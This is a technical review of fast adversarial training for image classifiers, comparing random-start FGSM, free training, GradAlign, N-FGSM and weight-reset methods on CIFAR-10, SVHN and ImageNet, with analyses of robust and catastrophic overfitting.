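| Radius | Training | Clean | PGD-50, 10 restarts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Random-start FGSM | 60.90 | 43.43 | 12.14 |
| 2 | Free, m = 4 | 64.37 | 43.28 | 52.20 |
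| 4 | Random-start FGSM | 55.45 | 30.18 | 12.14 |
| 4 | Free, m = 4 | 60.42 | 31.08 | 52.20 |

The faster method did not fully match free training, the slower one. The two are about equally robust at a radius of 2, but free training leads by 0.9 points at a radius of 4. It is also 3.5 and 5.0 points more accurate on clean images.

The times in the table are not quite a fair comparison, because only random-start FGSM training used mixed precision. With mixed precision for both, free training takes 38.76 hours and the speed-up falls from 4.3 to 3.2. With 32-bit arithmetic for both, random-start FGSM training takes 14.59 hours and the speed-up is 3.6. Mixed precision shortened ImageNet training by only 17% for random-start FGSM and 26% for free training.

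Resizing the images saved even less time per pass. An epoch of random-start FGSM training took 20 minutes in the first phase, 53 in the second and 96 in the third. Training made 30 passes on each minibatch in total, and one pass over all the minibatches took 24.3 minutes on average, compared with 25.3 for free training with images of a constant size. The large images at the end used up nearly all the time that the small ones had saved. Almost all of the speed-up therefore came from making 30 passes instead of 92, and resizing could have contributed only by making a short schedule work better.

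Wong and colleagues then gave free training the same techniques and the same amount of computation. At a radius of 4, with m = 3, they ran it for 15 epochs and then for 30. The 30-epoch run takes as many full passes as 15 epochs of random-start FGSM training. With the better of two step sizes, robust accuracy was 22.25% after 15 epochs and 27.81% after 30. Random-start FGSM training reached 30.18% with the same number of passes as the 30-epoch run, and the original free training reached 31.08% with three times as many. The paper lists the same clean accuracies for both lengths, probably because of a copying error, so the experiment is more informative about robustness than about clean accuracy.

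They warned that this does not prove free training cannot use the fast techniques. They had substituted it for FGSM training without tuning the techniques for it, and they thought more epochs might restore or even improve its original results. The warning matters because free training had needed a maximum learning rate five times lower on CIFAR-10.

Huang and colleagues later compared the two methods at an equal but much larger budget. They trained ResNet-50 with either 45 runs through ImageNet of free training with four replays or 90 epochs of random-start FGSM training. Both schedules make 180 passes on each minibatch. At a radius of 2, free training scored 40.80% under AutoAttack and random-start FGSM training scored 43.58%. Random-start FGSM training was also two points better on clean images, so it may have done worse in the 2020 experiment because of the very short schedule rather than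 the attack.

### What a 45% threshold hides

Wong and colleagues chose 45% because earlier work had reached about that level. A single threshold gives the time to one point on each method's curve, but the curves continue differently. Their longer runs on CIFAR-10 show this:

| Training | Time to reach 45% | Longer run | Robust accuracy in the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 6.34 minutes | 30 epochs, 12.17 minutes | 46.06 |
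| Free, m = 8 | 17.44 minutes | 96 epochs, 20.91 minutes | 46.18 |
| PGD-7 | 17.49 minutes | 40 epochs, 68.8 minutes | 50.69 |

At 45%, random-start FGSM training is 2.75 times as fast as free training. At about 46%, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because FGSM training needed twice as many epochs to gain the extra point. With still longer training, free training can do better. When Pan and Yao (2026) compared the two under an equal protocol, free training scored 1.3 points higher in almost the same time, although the single-step results varied widely between runs.

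PGD-7 training gained more than five points between 10 and 40 epochs, while further training did little for the single-step method. Rice and colleagues measured 46.8% robust accuracy after 50 epochs of random-start FGSM training with a cyclic schedule. They also trained an 18-layer network with PGD-10 on a longer conventional schedule, and its robust accuracy peaked at 53.3%. Their attack was weaker than PGD-50 with ten restarts, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, but the gap between the two methods is too large for the weaker attack to explain.

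If the threshold had been 50%, PGD-7 training would have reached it in about an hour, but random-start FGSM training probably never would have. A developer who needs 45% can use almost two-thirds less computation by training with a single-step attack, but training the most robust network possible takes more steps.

Training for more epochs also makes catastrophic overfitting more likely. Park and Lee reproduced the published robustness of random-start FGSM training with its original settings, but their network overfitted catastrophically when they extended training to 30 epochs. Wong and colleagues' networks had not done so in 30-epoch runs, so a small difference in set-up may determine whether it happens.

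### When extra epochs make a network less robust

Even PGD training can run for too many epochs. Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide residual network, training for 200 epochs and lowering the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then declined to 48.6% by the end, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly. Stopping at the peak would therefore have roughly halved the training time and avoided the loss of robustness.

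Rice and colleagues found this robust overfitting on every data set they tried:

| Data set | Radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The ImageNet figures come from further training a network that another group released. They are much noisier than the others, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. Clean accuracy also fell by about 13 points, which did not happen on CIFAR-10, so general instability may explain part of the decline.

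Stopping training at the right time avoids most of the drop in accuracy under attack. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the version of an 18-layer network that did best on them under attack. Its accuracy under attack on the test set was 53.1%, only 0.2 points below the best version at any point in training. Common remedies for ordinary overfitting, such as blanking out patches of the images or blending pairs of them, gave at most 51.2% at the end of training. Only additional unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping, peaking at 59.8%.

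Some theoretical work supports a link between training length and overfitting. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) derived an upper limit on the generalisation error that grows with the number of training steps and the size of the perturbation. They studied training spread across a network of computers and assumed a convex loss, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum, so the result does not directly cover deep networks.

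A short cyclic schedule can prevent robust overfitting by ending training before the overfitting begins. Rice and colleagues found that 50 epochs of random-start FGSM training finished at 46.8%, slightly above the best point of a conventional 200-epoch run. Shorter training left the network less robust, and longer training brought the overfitting back. With PGD-10, stretching the cyclic schedule to 300 epochs lowered peak and final robustness.

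Robust overfitting also makes the old training times a poor baseline. The original 205-epoch PGD-7 schedule probably kept training the network well past the point where it was most robust, so some of the epochs that the new schedule removed had been making it less robust. This may help explain why Wong and colleagues' 18-layer network was more robust after 40 epochs of PGD-7 training than the much larger network that Mądry and colleagues had trained.

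## Where a random start stops working: larger perturbations, gradient alignment and stronger noise

Wong and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results for a perturbation radius of 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried random-start FGSM training at every radius from 1 to 16 and found that robust accuracy drops to zero at 10. They argued that a random start helps only because it shortens the perturbation. They proposed a penalty, GradAlign, which prevents the collapse but makes training take about three times as long. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) prevented the collapse with stronger noise and no extra passes. Their perturbations are longer than those of ordinary FGSM, which is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation.

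### Radii from 1 to 16

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, with a cyclic schedule and the recommended step of 1.25 times the radius. They attacked each network at its training radius, using PGD-50 with ten restarts on 1,000 test images, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

Up to a radius of 6, all the methods compared were about equally robust, including zero-start FGSM training. Above 6, zero-start training collapsed. With a random start, FGSM training worked up to a radius of 9, but at 10 its robust accuracy was 0%.

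With early stopping, random-start FGSM training still reached 22.24% at a radius of 16, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training. Without early stopping, PGD-10 training reached 33.24%, about 11 points above the best random-start FGSM result.

The radius at which training collapses depends on the data and the network. De Jorge and colleagues also saw the 18-layer network collapse at 10 on CIFAR-10, but at 8 on CIFAR-100 and at 6 on SVHN. A wider 28-layer network collapsed at 8 on CIFAR-10. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues caused collapses at much smaller radii by adding features to the training images. These features help a network classify the images but are not enough to make it robust.

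On ImageNet, the two groups got opposite results at a radius of 6. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 20.6% for zero-start training and 0.1% for random-start training, which collapsed after about three epochs. De Jorge and colleagues measured 0.08% for zero-start training and 16.49% for random-start training. De Jorge and colleagues left out the changes in image size that Wong and colleagues used, which may have affected the results, but chance could also explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the runs with other seeds because it would have taken too much computation, and de Jorge and colleagues report one figure per setting with no spread.

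The groups agree that at radii of 2 and 4, zero-start training did not collapse and produced slightly more robust models than random-start training. The fast ImageNet result of 2020 therefore probably did not depend on the random start.

### Variety or length?

Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of a random start to more varied training examples. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed PGD-10 training so that every pixel value of the finished perturbation was pushed to −8 or +8, the only values that zero-start FGSM produces. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Intermediate values are evidently unnecessary when the attack takes ten steps, but the experiment did not test whether they help a single-step attack.

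Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested that case. They started the perturbation of each pixel value at −8 or +8 and took a step of 12, so after clipping it could only be −8, −4, 4 or 8. At its best epoch, the network reached 42.72% robust accuracy, compared with 42.69% for one trained with a uniform random start and a step of 8, so a single-step attack doesn't need to cover the whole range either.

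Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own explanation concerns the length of the perturbation, meaning the Euclidean length of the whole list of pixel changes. Let d be the number of pixel values. For a uniform random start and a step α between 0 and 2ε, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2} \;=\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

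The right-hand side is about 0.58 × ε√d when the step size is zero and grows to ε√d when the step size is 2ε. A zero-start FGSM perturbation always has length ε√d, so a random start either shortens the expected length or leaves it unchanged. For images with thousands of pixel values, the two sides of the inequality are almost equal.

With a radius ε of 8 and the recommended step of 1.25ε, or 10, a random start shortens the typical (root-mean-square) pixel change from 8 units to about 7. After the step, 62.5% of the values are at the full distance of 8, which contributes 0.625 × 64 = 40 to the mean square. The rest are between 2 and 8 units away, with a mean square of 28, and contribute 10.5. The total is 50.5, and its square root is 7.1, which matches the formula's result of 0.89ε.

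Length matters because FGSM assumes that the loss changes linearly. A second-order approximation includes the curvature that FGSM ignores:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives. FGSM maximises the middle term and ignores the last one, which grows with the square of the perturbation's length. Reducing the typical change from 8 to 7.1 reduces that square by 21%. Networks with ReLU units don't have a usable H everywhere, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured the error directly. They set some of the pixel changes to zero and left the rest at the full radius. Shorter perturbations gave a smaller error even though the largest change stayed the same.

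### Shortening the step without any noise

If length is what matters, zero-start FGSM with a step of 7 should work as well as a random start with a step of 10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran this comparison with early stopping:

| Start | Step | PGD-50, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 36.35 |
| Clean image | 7 | 45.35 |
| Random | 10 | 45.60 |

Shortening the step by one unit, without any randomness, added nine points and almost matched the random start. This is good evidence that length matters, at least in a 30-epoch run.

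The equivalence did not hold in longer training. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs without early stopping, again testing at a radius of 8. Zero-start training did not collapse with steps of up to 5, but steps of 6 and 7 left robust accuracy at 0.11% and 0.03%. Random-start training with a step of 8 did not collapse on the same schedule, even though its typical pixel change, by the formula above, is 6.5 units, larger than the zero-start step of 6 that failed.

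Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also stretched random-start perturbations to the full length of FGSM perturbations. Training still did not collapse if the step before stretching was at most three-quarters of the radius. With a shorter step, the perturbation's direction is closer to that of the random noise and further from that of the gradient's signs. They concluded that direction matters as well as length.

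Their MNIST results support this conclusion. R+FGSM, the older method with a half-radius random step, averaged 31.83% over five runs. A version that starts every pixel a full radius above or below its clean value and then takes a full-radius step averaged 80.64%. Both methods end up changing each pixel by −ε, 0 or +ε, and if the random signs are unrelated to the gradient's signs, about half the changes are zero in both. The perturbations are then equally varied and equally long, and the main difference is the point where training computes the gradient.

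### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

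If the loss gradient for a two-pixel image is (3, 4) at one point and (4, 3) at another, the cosine between the gradients is 0.96, and FGSM moves each pixel in the same direction at both points. If the second gradient is (4, −3) instead, the cosine is 0, and FGSM moves the second pixel in opposite directions at the two points. The gradient at one point is then a poor guide to the loss at the other.

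An untrained network has well-aligned gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 in a very wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights, and measured 0.85 in an untrained 18-layer network. This helps explain why FGSM training works at first. When the 18-layer network later collapsed, its alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

### GradAlign: a penalty for changing gradients

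GradAlign adds a penalty for poor alignment to the FGSM training loss:

$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

The perturbation δ comes from a single zero-start FGSM step. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at a radius of 8 and 2.0 at a radius of 16. The cosine does not depend on the size of the gradients, so making them all smaller does not reduce the penalty.

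The penalty is slow to compute because it contains gradients. Updating the weights requires computing how each weight affects the pixel gradients at both points, which means differentiating through a backward computation. This procedure, called double backpropagation, made training about three times as slow as FGSM training, or roughly equal to six full passes per minibatch. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, measured a larger slowdown of about four times. In their timings, GradAlign took eight times as long as ordinary training and PGD-10 took 11 times as long, so much of the time saved by using a single-step attack was lost.

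These are Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 results without early stopping:

| Training | Clean, radius 8 | PGD-50, radius 8 | Clean, radius 16 | PGD-50, radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-start FGSM | 85.16 | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.32 | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
| Free, m = 8 | 77.92 | 45.90 | 48.10 | 0.00 |
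| PGD-2 | 82.15 | 48.43 | 68.65 | 9.92 |
| PGD-10 | 81.88 | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

GradAlign's advantage is clearest at a radius of 16, where the other single-step methods have no robustness left. PGD-2 averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, which means only some runs collapsed. Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 raised the average to 29.80%.

At a radius of 8, GradAlign is harder to justify. PGD-2 training makes only three passes per minibatch and was slightly better on both clean and attacked images. Compared with random-start FGSM training, GradAlign's robust accuracy was 2.5 points higher, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of both methods by similar amounts, to 44.54% for GradAlign and 42.80% for the random start, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain GradAlign's higher robustness.

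Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with GradAlign at radii of 24 and 32, or when they trained for up to 200 epochs at a radius of 8. At a radius of 16, any λ between 0.25 and 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy. But when de Jorge and colleagues used a 200-epoch schedule that cuts the learning rate in large steps, training collapsed at a radius of 8 until they raised λ from 0.2 to 0.632. For a wide network on SVHN, they found no setting that worked well at radii of 6 or more.

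### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

Random-start FGSM training clips the sum of the noise and the gradient step to the radius. Suppose the radius is 8, the clean value of a pixel is 100 and the gradient is positive. If the noise were +13, the pixel would start at 113 and the step would take it to 121, but clipping would return it to 108. Clipping the noise alone would also give 108, so the gradient step would have no effect on that pixel. This happens more often as the noise gets larger.

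De Jorge and colleagues removed this conflict by treating the noise as a change to the training image, like a random crop, and not as part of the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, handles each minibatch as follows:

1. Add uniform noise η between −2ε and 2ε to every pixel value.
2. Run a full pass on the noisy images to get the pixel gradients.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, without clipping around the clean image.
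4. Run a second full pass on the result and update the weights.

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}(-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon)$$

The pixel in the example now stays at 121, 21 units from its clean value, so a training image can lie far outside the region the attacker can reach in the test. With noise of −13, the pixel would go from 87 to 95. N-FGSM still needs only two full passes.

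Dropping the clipping and strengthening the noise both help. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had already dropped the clipping while keeping the noise within the radius, which raised the largest workable radius from 8 to 11 on their 200-epoch schedule. Stronger noise also allows a longer step without collapse. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests at a radius of 8, noise of up to 4 units worked with a step of 8 (47.93% robust accuracy) but collapsed with a step of 10. Noise of up to 8 units worked with a step of 10 (49.68%) but collapsed with a step of 12. With noise of up to 16 units, a step of 10 gave 49.77%, but clean accuracy fell to 76.49%, about four points lower than with a step of 8, so de Jorge and colleagues kept the shorter step.

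### Results across radii

De Jorge and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, training an 18-layer network for 30 epochs with each of three seeds. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Training | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 10 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 66.12 | 46.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 67.13 | 48.14 | 40.75 | 34.51 | 26.64 |
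| N-FGSM | 67.09 | 48.12 | 41.56 | 36.43 | 27.67 |
| PGD-2 | 67.62 | 49.58 | 43.30 | 38.13 | 9.60 |
| PGD-10 | 68.29 | 51.33 | 45.02 | 39.93 | 32.22 |

N-FGSM matches or beats GradAlign's robust accuracy at radii of 8 and above, with about a third of the computation. This also holds under AutoAttack, where N-FGSM reaches 44.36% and GradAlign 44.11% at a radius of 8, and 19.00% and 18.40% at 16. N-FGSM did not collapse at radii of 20 and 24 either, though its robust accuracy was only 20.62% and 15.30%.

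Single-step N-FGSM still trails PGD-10 by 3.2 points at a radius of 8 and by 4.6 at 16, though it makes two passes per minibatch instead of 11. The gap is wider on SVHN, at 8.3 points for a radius of 8 and 11.5 for a radius of 12. On CIFAR-10, PGD-2 makes three passes and beats N-FGSM by about 1.5 points at radii of 8 to 12, but it becomes unreliable at 16.

The extra robustness also comes with lower accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 8, N-FGSM classified 80.58% of them correctly, compared with 84.05% for random-start training and 80.71% for PGD-10.

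N-FGSM's default settings did not work everywhere. For the wide network, de Jorge and colleagues doubled the noise to 4ε at a radius of 16 on CIFAR-10, and shortened the step at radii of 10 and 12 on SVHN. On ImageNet, N-FGSM led random-start training by only about one point, and at radii of 4 and 6 that lead depended partly on a learning-rate schedule they found by accident while debugging. On the 200-epoch schedule for CIFAR-10, N-FGSM did not collapse, but robust overfitting reduced its accuracy from 48.48% at the best epoch to 36.56% at the end.

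Niu and colleagues reached almost the same method by simplifying GradAlign. They first replaced its penalty on gradients with one on differences between the network's outputs for adversarial versions of the clean and noisy images, which avoided double backpropagation and took about half as long. They then removed the penalty and trained only on the noisy adversarial images, with noise of up to three times the radius. At a radius of 16, this version scored 29.40% over five seeds, compared with 27.00% for GradAlign and 32.86% for PGD-10. With weaker noise, up to one radius, it averaged only 16.36%, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

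### How longer perturbations can help

These results conflict with the idea that a random start works merely by shortening the perturbation. With noise up to 2ε and a step of ε, the expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(\frac{(2\varepsilon)^2}{3} + \varepsilon^2\right) = \frac{7}{3}\,d\,\varepsilon^2$$

At a radius of 8, the typical pixel change is therefore 12.2 units, compared with 8 for zero-start FGSM, which collapses at this radius, and 7.1 for the recommended random start. De Jorge and colleagues, as well as Niu and colleagues, presented their results as evidence against the earlier claim.

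Making the training perturbation longer works only if the added length comes from noise. When de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the FGSM step without adding noise, robust accuracy stayed at zero. Random-start training at a radius of 12 gave 0% robust accuracy even when they tested the model at a radius of 8.

Separating the length of the noise from the length of the step resolves part of the conflict. FGSM uses a linear approximation only from the point where it computes the gradient to the end of the step. In N-FGSM that point is the noisy image, so the noise adds to the distance from the clean image but not to the distance over which the approximation must hold, which is still 8 units per pixel.

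But this can't be the whole explanation, because zero-start FGSM collapses even though it also moves each pixel by 8 units from the point where it computes the gradient. Measuring from that point also weakens the original argument. With a random start and a step of 10, the typical distance from the noisy start to the final value is 7.6 units, so the approximation has to hold over a distance only 5% shorter than in zero-start FGSM. The lemma's figure of 7.1 is the distance from the clean image, but random-start training computes the gradient at the noisy start.

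A better explanation is that training on noisy images makes the loss closer to linear. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found smooth surfaces for N-FGSM and GradAlign but distorted ones for collapsed networks. The collapse alone could explain that difference. Niu and colleagues have stronger evidence because they found that noise also raised gradient alignment in ordinary training, where no collapse can occur.

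Altering the training images did not generally help. Three other common methods were tested in FGSM training: blanking out patches, blending pairs of images, and pasting part of one image into another. None raised gradient alignment, and robust accuracy at a radius of 16 was 0% with each.

On this account, Andriushchenko and Flammarion were right that FGSM training fails when the gradient changes too much within the radius, but their explanation of how a random start helps was too narrow. A shorter step only needs the loss to be linear over a smaller distance, while noise and GradAlign make the loss more linear. We can't yet tell from this account how much noise a given network needs, which is why the settings still had to change between data sets.

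*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) offers another remedy that takes little compute. It attributes the collapse to gradients that become concentrated in a few pixels. An FGSM step moves every pixel equally, regardless of this concentration. The paper's method measures the concentration and adapts the shape of the step to it, without noise or double backpropagation, and it avoided a collapse at a radius of 8.

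## What happens inside a run that collapses

Robustness and gradient alignment can both collapse within one epoch of FGSM training, so a log with one entry per epoch can't show what changes first. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded several collapses in finer detail and concluded that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss. Other researchers blame attack steps that lower the loss, class-specific patterns in the perturbations, or the loss of features that several classes share.

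### A collapse at intervals of 100 minibatches

Pan trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with zero-start FGSM and a radius of 8, following the protocol of the FastAT Benchmark. This protocol keeps a running average of the weights. After every minibatch, the average w̄ moves slightly towards the current weights w:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

Pan saved w and w̄ every 100 minibatches, about four times per epoch, and tested both. Before each test, Pan recomputed the batch normalisation statistics from 4,096 training images, because an averaged network with outdated statistics does no better than guessing.

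Three runs with different seeds all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Over one interval of 100 minibatches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00, meaning the single FGSM step was by then unrelated to the direction that would fool the network. The averaged network kept a robust accuracy of 44 to 46% and a cosine of 0.75 to 0.83 throughout.

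Checkpoints every 25 minibatches showed that the main fall in robustness took only 75 minibatches. The cosine gave some warning, declining from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 minibatches before PGD-10 accuracy began to fall. A developer who tests once per epoch would usually miss this.

A weak test attack can also hide the collapse. While PGD-10 was defeating the network, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2 units rose to 86%. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6 units, and gradient masking makes even those steps ineffective.

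Some images lost their robustness earlier than others. Pan followed 1,000 validation images. Of those the network initially classified correctly under attack, 16% failed at least 100 minibatches before the median image. These images already had small margins between the score of the correct class and the highest wrong score. A second, independently trained network lost images in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48, so the order depends partly on the images.

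### From the average to the collapsed weights

To test whether the training loss reflects the collapse, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

For example, if a weight is 0.10 in the average and 0.14 in the current network, it is 0.11 at α = 0.25. Pan used 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after, and computed a new FGSM attack at each point along the line.

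The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on all 12 lines. On the six lines that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69 to 77% of its robustness, and the steep part of the drop began 60 to 80% of the way along. Pan estimated the difference in sensitivity at roughly ten to one.

That ratio probably makes the loss look flatter than it is. The protocol uses label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of about 64% and each of the other nine about 4%. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it cannot go below about 1.44, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change in the loss is then 0.11 to 0.17, which is 13 to 20% of the range between those two values. Robustness still changes more than the loss, but by a factor closer to four or five.

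The starting point also matters because averaging weights often lowers the loss by itself, so comparing averaged with current weights could hide an improvement from the collapse. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion described, accuracy on FGSM images doubled at the collapse, which would normally lower the training loss considerably. Pan found no such drop in loss at the collapsed end of the line.

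### Does training resist the drift?

In gradient descent with learning rate η, the expected movement of the weights along a direction v is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle \Delta w, v\rangle = -\eta\,\langle \nabla L, v\rangle$$

If the loss hardly changes along v, the right-hand side is close to zero. Pan infers that training does not push the weights back to the robust region. This follows from the measured flatness, at least along the lines that Pan tested.

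Pan's explanation of how the weights got there is more speculative. Pan proposes that random variation between minibatches moves the weights along the flat direction and nothing brings them back. But training did not follow the straight line from the average, and flatness along that line does not rule out a strong push along the curved path that training took. Pan calls the three propositions behind the theory informal.

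In the second proposition, Pan assumes that the drift has no persistent bias and concludes that it grows with the number of steps T in the weights but shrinks as 1/T in their average. The claim about the average is wrong for a pure random walk, because the average of all positions so far has a third of the variance of the current position, so its variance also grows with T.

A simpler explanation for the average's survival is that it lags behind the weights. With a decay of 0.9995, the latest 100 minibatches contribute only 4.9% of the average, so just after a collapse it still consists almost entirely of earlier weights. But this lag cannot easily explain why some averages never collapse. Pan examined 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, trained with several methods. In four, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights, and in the other seven it never did. Unless the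 weights later recovered, those seven averages must eventually have consisted mostly of collapsed weights, yet they remained robust. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy uses the averaged weights as a backup. After every epoch, Pan measures the robustness of the current weights with a PGD-10 attack on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy under this attack is more than eight percentage points below its best value so far, training continues from the averaged weights. Pan allows at most five of these resets, at least three epochs apart.

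The reset is only part of the method. It works with a training loss that Pan designed to keep the average robust:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(z_c, y) + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2 + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_*$$

Here z_c and z_a are the network's output scores for the clean and altered versions of a picture, and CE is the cross-entropy with label smoothing. The second term penalises differences between the two sets of scores for each picture. The third penalises the differences across the whole minibatch of B pictures, using a measure of matrix size called the nuclear norm. The loss compares only the clean picture's scores with the correct label, and the two penalties push the altered picture's scores towards the clean ones. The attack takes one step, starting with each pixel half a radius above or below its clean value.

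Without resets, this base method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for each seed.

| Seed | Without resets | With resets | Resets used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50.7 | 50.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.57 | 50.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.48 | 50.61 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | about 50.7 | 50.60 | 0 |

Pan's text and per-seed table are inconsistent on whether the third run had three resets or four. The mean with resets is 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for multi-step training with weight averaging in the benchmark. Each run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest single-step methods with two full passes per minibatch and about two hours for multi-step training. Pan's method needs a third pass because it trains on both clean and altered images. The benchmark protocol already requires the PGD-10 check, so the check adds no computation there. Elsewhere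 it would add about 80 full passes per epoch, or 7%.

In the table, only the run with seed 2 shows a reset rescuing a run. The run with seed 1 collapsed without the reset rule and survived with it, even though the rule never triggered a reset. Pan notes that adding measurements to the code changes the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse.

Further experiments on that seed show that both returning to the average and doing so early mattered. Raising the threshold from eight points to ten left training unchanged until epoch 18 but delayed the reset by one epoch. By then the average included too many collapsed weights, and the network finished at 7.94%. A reset at a fixed epoch, without any check on robustness, gave 49.99%. Replacing the reset with further regularisation gave 7.05%.

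Eight points is a reasonable threshold for this method. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, validation accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it was at least 9.6 points below. A threshold of five points gave similar results, and a threshold of three caused unnecessary resets but little damage.

Four successful runs are weak evidence that the method is reliable. Even if it collapsed in 53% of runs, four in a row would succeed about one time in 20. The reset also works only if accuracy on the validation images shows the collapse. In one collapsed run without resets, test accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 25.6% while validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2%, so no threshold on validation accuracy would have caught the collapse.

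The method reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, higher than the benchmark's other single-step methods. But no reset occurred in those runs, which used the base method with penalties that Pan adjusted for each data set.

Resets do not fix plain zero-start FGSM training, the method in which Pan measured the drift. It reached 38.34% with resets, compared with 37.28% in Pan and Yao's benchmark with weight averaging and no resets. When Pan removed the limits on resets, one run triggered 68 of them in 100 epochs. Pan attributes the failure to a persistent bias in this method's drift, which eventually drags the average along with the weights. The theory of unbiased drift therefore does not apply to this method, even though its runs inspired the theory. Pan argues that the penalties in the base method remove the bias, which is why its average can serve as a backup.

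### Attack steps that lower the loss

An FGSM step should raise the loss. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, found that for some training images it does the opposite. If η is the random start and δ the attack step, an abnormal adversarial example is one for which

$$L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y) > L(\theta,\, x+\eta+\delta,\, y)$$

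The attack step can lower the loss where the loss surface is sharply curved. For instance, the loss might be 1.2 at the random start and 0.9 after the step.

Lin and colleagues counted these examples during random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16. A few appeared before the collapse. The number was 19 times as high in epoch 9, when robustness collapsed, and about 66 times as high an epoch later. During the collapse, the count rose from 0 to 70 in 18 weight updates as robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero.

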